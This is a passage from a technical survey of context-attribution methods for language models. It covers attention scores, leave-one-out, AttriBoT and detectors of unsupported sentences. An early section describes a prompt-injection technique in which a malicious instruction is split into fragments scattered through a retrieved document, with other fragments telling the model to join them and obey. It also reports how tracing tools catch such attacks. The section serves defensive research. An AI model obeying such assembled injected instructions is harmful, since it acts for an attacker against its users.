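With five copies, a random half of the context nearly always contains at least one of the other four, so ContextCite rarely measures the effect of a particular copy. That copy's score falls from 3.4 to 0.4, and Lasso may shrink it to zero. Keeping one passage at a time handles copies perfectly but fails when the model must combine two passages.

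Attackers can exploit this last weakness. Wang and colleagues split each malicious instruction into four parts and scattered them through a document. Two parts each held half of a command, and the other two told the model to join the halves and obey. RAGOrigin, a tracing tool that scores each passage separately, had matched AttnTrace on repeated copies while taking less than half as long. On the split instructions, 32% to 33% of its picks were right, compared with 78% to 84% for AttnTrace. A model that writes an answer from several passages can attend to all of them, so an attention-based method does not need to test combinations of passages. The comparison did not include plain averaging.

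The scoring of planted text also favours attention over leave-one-out. Every planted copy counts as a right answer, even if the model relied on only one, so a method that gives similar scores to similar passages does well. Copies still cause a problem for attention, because the copies split the attention between them.

Even without an attack, search systems often return several pages that state the same fact. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, strongly recommend removing duplicates before applying leave-one-out, but passages that give the same fact in different words are harder to detect. The simplest check is to hide all the suspected passages together. When Wang and colleagues removed the five pieces that AttnTrace had ranked highest, the share of wrong answers fell from 57–86% to 1–3% across six kinds of planted instruction, with three copies each.

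### Removal tests on ordinary answers

OmniTrace has the broadest removal test of attention on text that was not planted for the test. Yan and colleagues hid the top-ranked fifth of a video or audio clip, or the top two of 15 quotes. The table shows the lift per token.

| Ranking | Qwen2.5-Omni: video | audio | documents | MiniCPM-o: video | audio | documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.248 |
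| Self-citation | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.184 | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0.267 |
| Summed attention | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 | 0.050 | 0.193 | 0.453 |

(The self-citation figures cover only the answers in which the model cited something.)

On Qwen2.5-Omni, attention achieved 96% of leave-one-out's lift on video, 77% on audio and 95% on documents. On MiniCPM-o, it achieved 65%, 72% and 23%. The document result for MiniCPM-o is less than half of what embedding similarity achieved, so an ordinary text search would find the influential quotes more reliably for that model. Yan and colleagues chose the method's settings on Qwen2.5-Omni, so MiniCPM-o is the fairer test of how the method would perform on an unfamiliar model.

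The size of the effect matters as well as the share that attention recovered. A lift of 0.351 means that hiding the two top-ranked quotes left a typical output token about 30% less probable than hiding two random quotes did. On video, attention recovered 96% of the effect, but the lift was only 0.016, a difference of less than 2%.

The ranking beats chance on most individual questions, but how often depends on the model and the type of input. For documents, hiding the two quotes with the highest attention scores hurt the answer more than hiding random ones in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5-Omni and 98% for Qwen3-Omni-30B, but in only 64% for MiniCPM-o. For video and audio, the figure was between 72% and 78% for all three models, so about a quarter of the rankings for recordings were no better than a random choice, even where the average was clearly positive.

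Yan and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the source of a particular sentence or only the parts of the input that matter for the whole answer. They hid the top spans for one sentence and compared its drop with the average drop of the other sentences. On documents, with Qwen2.5-Omni, the target sentence dropped by 0.245 more per token, compared with 0.286 when leave-one-out chose the spans. On video, the difference was 0.007, compared with 0.022 for leave-one-out. The attention scores therefore distinguished between sentences, but only slightly on video.

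Leave-one-out is a useful reference here but not an upper limit. By definition, it picks the best single span to hide. It does not necessarily pick the best group, because it never hides two spans together. This shows up as the hidden share of a video grows:

| Share of the video hidden | Attention as a share of leave-one-out's lift, MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 147% |
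| 50% | 194% |

Attention does better than leave-one-out when the test hides enough of the input to cover whole scenes. Adjacent seconds are nearly identical, so leave-one-out, which hides them one at a time, gives each a low score, while attention can give the whole scene a high one. A claim that a method "recovers 96% of leave-one-out" therefore depends on how much the tester hides, and in repetitive material it may reflect the weakness of leave-one-out as a reference.

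Results also vary among text-only models. Liu and colleagues summed attention over each sentence or paragraph, and over all heads and layers, then checked how highly this ranked the spans that mattered most under leave-one-out. Attention scored about 10 points higher out of 100 with Qwen 2.5 72B than with Llama 3.1 70B, which they call surprising. In the AT2 experiments, plain averaging worked much better for Llama-3.1-8B than for Phi-3.5-mini. Neither model size nor family predicts these results in any obvious way, so the only safe course is to test the method on the model in question.

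### Removal has become cheaper

The main argument for using attention is that removing spans to test their effect takes too much computation. Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model per span, so for a document of several hundred sentences it could take far more computation than generating the answer did.

AttriBoT reduces this cost with four techniques:

- **Reusing computation.** Hiding sentence 30 does not affect the keys and values of sentences 1 to 29, so the program can keep them from the first run. This saves about half of the calculations in theory, and made the test 1.6 times as fast in practice.
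- **Testing paragraphs before sentences.** The program hides whole paragraphs, keeps only those with the largest drops, and then hides single sentences within them. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's drop had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' drops.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family runs the removals on the large model's answer. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88.
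- **Letting the small model make a shortlist.** The large model then tests only the spans that the small one ranked highest. The ten best spans according to the 8-billion-parameter Llama included 85% of those that stood out for the large model.

Testing paragraphs first and using a smaller model both reduce computation, and the savings multiply. For a document of 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, leave-one-out runs the model 50 times on 49 sentences, for a total of 2,450 sentences. Testing paragraphs first requires ten runs on 45 sentences. If the program keeps two paragraphs, it needs another ten runs on nine sentences, for a total of 540. A model with 1 billion parameters instead of 70 billion also does about one-seventieth of the work per sentence, so the whole procedure uses less than 1/300 of the computation.

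Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of this size on question answering, and report that tracing an answer could take one-thirtieth as long as generating it. At that speed, the ranking agreed with human-marked evidence on HotpotQA about 10% less well than exact leave-one-out did.

In the example, replaying the answer once through the large model to recover its attention weights would take over six times as much compute as all 20 removal runs on the small one. For Llama 3.1 70B, some combination of AttriBoT's techniques was both faster and more accurate than the attention baseline on all three question sets. For Qwen 2.5 72B, attention did well enough that no combination was both faster and more accurate. Saving attention weights during generation still takes less compute than replaying the answer or running the removals on a small model, and the weights come from the model that wrote the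 answer. A small model's removal scores only estimate the large model's, and the estimate gets somewhat worse if the two models come from different families.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method in which the number of runs does not depend on the length of the prompt. The method gives each token a value from 0 (visible) to 1 (hidden), rather than only showing or hiding it. The log-probability of the output is then a function of all these values, and one backward pass gives its slope with respect to every value at once. The slopes are accurate only for small changes, so they can be far off for a token that is hidden completely. To correct for this, the method changes all the values together in random directions, records how the slopes change, and uses these records to estimate the curvature and higher-order terms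 for each token.

To estimate the leave-one-out values of all n tokens to within an error of about ε, it needs a number of runs proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula does not include n, so a prompt of 80,000 tokens needs no more runs than one of 8,000, although each run takes longer. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

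The guarantee holds with 99% probability and requires the function to be "stable", meaning its higher-order terms shrink quickly and do not grow with the length of the prompt. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this requirement, and the method estimated the values accurately on a small retrieval task. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one because it also tracks derivatives, so the method saves the most on long prompts with thousands of candidate tokens. For 15 quotes, hiding them one by one is simpler.

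AttriBoT and the sketching method both approximate leave-one-out, so they also miss text that is repeated, such as an instruction that appears five times. But they need less compute, which makes it practical to solve this problem by hiding groups of similar passages together.

### Why the tests disagree

In the OmniTrace results for Qwen2.5-Omni on documents, the removal methods had the largest lift but matched the annotations less well than embedding similarity did. Attention had a slightly smaller lift and matched the annotations best. Repetition could explain part of this. Suppose the museum article states the price of the new wing in both its text and a photo caption. An annotator marks both places, and attention probably gives both fairly high scores. Leave-one-out gives both low scores, because the model can still write "40 million euros" when only one of them is removed.

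Other cases arise because the text that supports an output may not be the text that influenced it. An annotator may mark a fact that the model had already learned in training, or the model may have misinterpreted a passage that no annotator would mark.

The way text is hidden also affects the result. When Yan and colleagues replaced a random passage with blank tokens, the answer's log-probability fell by 0.03 per token, but it fell by 1.70 when they replaced every token in the passage with the same average embedding, whichever passage they chose. The larger drop comes from giving the model an input unlike anything in its training, so it would be a poor basis for ranking the passages. For video and audio, the two replacements gave nearly the same lift.

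Yan and colleagues hid the quotes that annotators had marked and compared the lift with the lift from hiding the two quotes with the highest attention scores. This comparison helps to distinguish a fault in the attention scores from a fault in the test.

| Model | Lift of human-marked quotes | Lift of attention's top quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.267 | 0.316 |
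| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.334 | 0.105 |

(Each lift is relative to random sets of the same size, and the number of marked quotes varies by question.)

For the two Qwen models, removing the quotes with the highest attention scores affected the output more than removing the quotes annotators marked as relevant, so a disagreement with the annotators is not necessarily an error. For MiniCPM-o, removing the annotators' quotes had three times the effect of removing the high-attention ones. Weighting the late layers equally missed quotes that were important by both human judgment and the removal test.

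## What does it mean when no span stands out?

Picking the span with the highest score always produces a source, even for a sentence that the model did not take from the input. Suppose the museum summary ends with "The mayor attended the opening", which the model made up. If the four source sentences have span scores of 0.011, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.010 for every token of this sentence, sentence 1 is the attended source. ClinTrace's vote doesn't prevent this, because sentence 1 has the highest score for every token, even though it leads by only 0.001.

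To remedy this, ClinTrace checks whether the top score is high in absolute terms, and OmniTrace checks whether it is high relative to the scores of other spans.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

ClinTrace records the winning span score of each output token:

c(t) = the largest s(t, j) over all source sentences j

The groundedness score of an output sentence is the mean or maximum of c(t) over its tokens. For the headline "Free wing" in the earlier example, the winning scores are 0.40 and 0.55, so the mean is 0.475. Sentences scoring below a chosen cut-off go to a clinician for review, which Yan and colleagues call abstention.

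Diffuse attention is only one possible cause of a low score. A token's highest score is 0.02 if its mean attention is 0.02 on each of ten source sentences, and also if it is 0.02 on one sentence and zero on the others. The score also depends on how many sentences the source has and how long they are, so a cut-off that suits a four-sentence radiology report may not suit a long conversation.

OmniTrace uses a relative rule instead. It labels a unit as a source if

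score of the unit ≥ 1.5 × the mean score of the other units of the same kind

where the kinds are text passages, images, seconds of audio and seconds of video. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes nothing, so the rule doesn't need a separate cut-off for each model. If the scores are nearly equal, no unit qualifies and the label is empty.

The two rules can give completely different results. The table shows the span scores for two output sentences, averaged over each sentence's tokens. The absolute cut-off is 0.02.

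| Span scores | Absolute cut-off | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030, 0.029, 0.028, 0.029 | accepts the sentence | names no source |
| 0.003, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | flags the sentence | names the first span |

An empty label can also mean that too many units are relevant. Suppose some of 15 quotes are relevant, and each scores twice as high as each irrelevant one. The rule labels all the relevant quotes if there are five but none if there are six, because each relevant quote raises the average that scores are compared against.

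In practice, the rule rarely returns an empty label. For whole responses from the two Qwen models, Yan and colleagues found empty labels on 11% to 14% of audio questions, 2% of video questions, and no document questions. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, the label was never empty. Quote length may partly explain the result on documents, because a quote much longer than the others can have enough summed attention to pass the threshold even if its content is irrelevant.

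They chose the factor of 1.5 because it best matched human-marked sources on 200 other document questions. For audio and video, no other value was reliably better. Hiding the labelled units lowered the output's probability more than hiding random ones in all nine combinations of model and input. This result supports using the rule to shorten a ranking to a few sources, but it doesn't show that sentences with empty labels are unsupported, which would require a separate test.

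### Do low scores flag unsupported sentences?

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace's groundedness score this way. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge, one summary sentence at a time, whether the source document supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. They counted partly supported sentences as unsupported, which put about 38% of each model's sentences in that category. They compared groundedness with embedding similarity, which is the highest similarity between the summary sentence and any source sentence, as measured by a separate text encoder.

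| | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, groundedness | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| AUROC, embedding similarity | 0.764 | 0.697 |
| Unsupported among the 20 lowest, groundedness | 20 | 15 |
| Unsupported among the 20 lowest, embedding similarity | 20 | 10 |

For HuatuoGPT, the medical model, attention did as well as the text encoder. For Qwen3-8B, attention did clearly worse overall, although it beat the text encoder among the 20 lowest-scoring sentences, which are less than 1% of the total.

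Of HuatuoGPT's 3,000 sentences, 61.7% were supported. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth raised the supported share to 72.6% among the rest, which means that about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were unsupported. A reviewer who checked only those 600 would spend little time on supported sentences, but would miss about 660 unsupported ones among the other 2,400. Withholding 60% of the sentences raised the supported share to 80.4%.

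For Qwen3-8B, withholding up to 60% of the sentences raised the share of remaining sentences that were supported only from 62.2% to between 64% and 65%. When fewer than 20% of the sentences remained, this share fell below 62.2%, so the sentences with the highest scores were less reliable than average.

These results are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever pooling rule turned out better for each model. Someone applying ClinTrace to a third model would need labelled sentences to find out which rule works.

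Yan and colleagues also tried the standard deviation of a sentence's token scores. The AUROC was 0.275 for HuatuoGPT and 0.390 for Qwen3-8B, which they count as poor performance. But values this far below 0.5 mean that unsupported sentences tended to have more uneven token scores. Reversing the ranking gives 0.725 for HuatuoGPT and 0.610 for Qwen3-8B, the latter higher than the result of any rule they report for that model. The reversed rule would also need a test on new data, since it too was chosen after seeing the results.

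They suggest that medical training made HuatuoGPT's attention more useful for detecting errors. However, the two models differ in more than medical training, because HuatuoGPT builds on an earlier Qwen model. Comparing one model before and after medical training would provide better evidence.

### Scores that fall with position

Groundedness also tends to fall from the beginning of a summary to the end. The table shows the scores and Claude's judgments for the four examples that Yan and colleagues print, all written by Qwen3-8B.

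| Example | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about a skin condition | 0.027, supported | 0.023, partly | 0.020, partly | 0.016, unsupported |
| Dialogue about diabetes insipidus | 0.025, supported | 0.023, partly | 0.018, partly | 0.015, unsupported |
| Report on a chest X-ray | 0.034, unsupported | 0.035, supported | 0.023, supported | 0.021, partly |
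| Report on fluid around the lungs | 0.035, unsupported | 0.033, supported | 0.022, partly | 0.022, supported |

The two dialogues are not strong evidence for the method, because ranking the sentences by position alone gives exactly the same order. They also use mean pooling, which hardly beat chance for this model.

Part of the fall probably comes from the prompt putting the source document last. Attention heads tend to favour nearby tokens. When the model starts writing, those tokens are mostly from the document, but later they are from its own summary.

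In both radiology examples, "sentence 1" is only the header "IMPRESSION:". It contains no clinical information, but it has the highest score in one example and is 0.001 below the highest in the other. Yan and colleagues attribute this to strong attention to the instruction, but their formula counts only attention to the source sentences. A more likely reason is that the header comes at the start. If Qwen3-8B often wrote such headers, they would also help explain why its highest-scoring sentences were less reliable than average.

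A score that falls with position can look predictive if errors become more common towards the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how well documents supported the claims in each fifth of a long summary. For Llama-3.1-8B and Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, the average support score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Llama's attention also shifted towards its own earlier text. Mistral-7B showed no such shift, and its support scores fell much less or rose.

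For Llama, position alone would therefore flag some unsupported text. ClinTrace's AUROC compares sentences from all positions, so it may partly reflect this effect. Comparing only sentences at the same position would show how much the attention scores add beyond position.

### Dependence on the sources is not correctness

OmniTrace tests more directly what low attention means. Yan and colleagues added up each sentence's attention to all the source units and compared the total with how much the sentence depended on them. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rank correlation was 0.60 on both audio and documents, but only 0.26 on video. So total attention is a fair guide to whether a sentence draws on the input, at least for this model on audio and documents.

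The share of attention on the input was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. A low share on the audio flagged Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74, but the method failed for video, documents and MiniCPM-o. We would expect this if a model often misreads the right passage. When it turns "40 million euros" into "14 million euros", it may attend to the source sentence as strongly as when it copies the figure correctly.

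### Lookback Lens, a trained detector

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, had already used attention to detect unsupported text, with a classifier that learns how much each head should count. For every head, they compute

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

where C is the head's average attention per source token and G is its average attention per token that the model has generated. They average each head's ratio over a stretch of output and feed the results, 1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B, into a logistic regression.

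This method needs labelled examples, unlike ClinTrace. GPT-4o marked the unsupported stretches in Llama's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. The table shows the AUROC for the stretches GPT-4o marked and for eight-token windows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Marked stretches | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other questions | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Summaries | Other summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
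| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.660 |

The window results are closer to practical use because a user doesn't know in advance where an unsupported stretch begins and ends. The detector worked well on the task it was trained on but lost much of its accuracy on the other. Classifiers that use the model's hidden states transferred even worse, with an AUROC below 0.6 on windows.

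The learned coefficients may help explain why a plain average can fail. More attention to the source went with supported text for some heads and with unsupported text for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group keeps the output consistent with what the model has already written. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, a detector scored 0.853 with all the heads, 0.754 with only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, and 0.744 with only the 100 most negative. ClinTrace gives every head the same positive weight, so opposite signals can cancel out.

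The lookback ratio also depends on position. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to 1,000 source tokens and 0.10 to 20 generated tokens. The ratio is 0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.005) = 0.06. Later, the head gives 0.25 to the source and 0.15 to 100 generated tokens, so the ratio is 0.00025 / (0.00025 + 0.0015) = 0.14. It has more than doubled even though the source receives less attention.

A trained detector doesn't carry over easily to other models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained the Lookback Lens classifier on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to chance. For one unsupported token, the ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.04. Matching similar heads across models raised the AUROC to 0.571, still below the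 0.598 of a detector based on the probabilities of the output tokens.

Their own detector, which doesn't depend on the order of the heads, reached 0.694, or 0.656 without token probabilities. Attention therefore contains some signal that unfamiliar models share, but a fixed list of heads isn't enough to detect it. *AggTruth* (2025) also trains a detector, but uses only the attention from generated tokens to the provided passage.

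### When the model already knows the answer

Removing the source document can detect unsupported sentences without using attention scores. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, runs a model over an answer with and without the document and flags sentences whose average log-probability hardly changes. The method needs no training, and its AUROC on RAGTruth, a dataset with human-marked errors, was between 0.717 and 0.745 for six models. An AI judge and a fact-checking model that read the whole document were more accurate.

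The method was weakest on short factual questions, where the model can answer from memory. It would probably flag "the German capital" in the museum summary, because the phrase is almost as likely without the article.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this problem by controlling what a model knows. They trained Llama and Qwen models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared attributions before and after. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with a document made from six passages, three from the training collection and three from texts the models had not seen in this training.

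The models did learn the material. Without any document, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Trinh and colleagues then applied four attribution methods, including *ContextCite* and *AttriBoT*, to the models before and after training. They compared the two rankings of the passages with a measure of agreement that weights the top ranks most heavily and equals 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32, so some of the rankings agreed little more than they would by chance.

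Scores from the three methods based on the output's probability generally fell after training. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already learned its content in training.

If a passage's score falls after the model learns the same facts, whether the drop is an error depends on what the score should measure. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But if the model no longer relies on the passage, the lower score correctly describes the passage's influence. Further training can also change how a model processes documents in general, so comparing it with a model trained on unrelated text would help isolate the effect of the new knowledge.

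They also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training collection or from the unseen texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This test used only questions that the model could answer without the document after training but not before. The model may not have needed any of the six passages to answer them, including the unseen ones, which would make the passages hard to tell apart by influence.

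None of the four methods uses attention weights. One of them, TokenShapley, compares the model's hidden states for the answer with those for the document, and its scores changed only slightly after training. Attention might behave similarly, because a head can attend to a passage even if the model would have given the same answer without it. The attended source would then support the answer without having influenced it much. Attention could also move away from a passage that the model no longer needs, and a groundedness score would then flag a sentence that is true and supported. Finding out which happens would require repeating the experiment with attention weights.

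The third sentence in the summary of ClinTrace's dialogue about a skin condition says that the patient's condition, acanthosis nigricans, is associated with insulin resistance. This is established medical knowledge, but neither the doctor nor the patient had mentioned it. The sentence's low score of 0.020 is consistent with the model producing the statement from memory and doesn't indicate that the statement is false.

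Other internal signals may identify the source of an answer more directly. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) found that a linear classifier can identify from a model's hidden states whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory, even when the two agree. Relying on the wrong source made errors much more likely, but many errors still occurred when the model used the right one.
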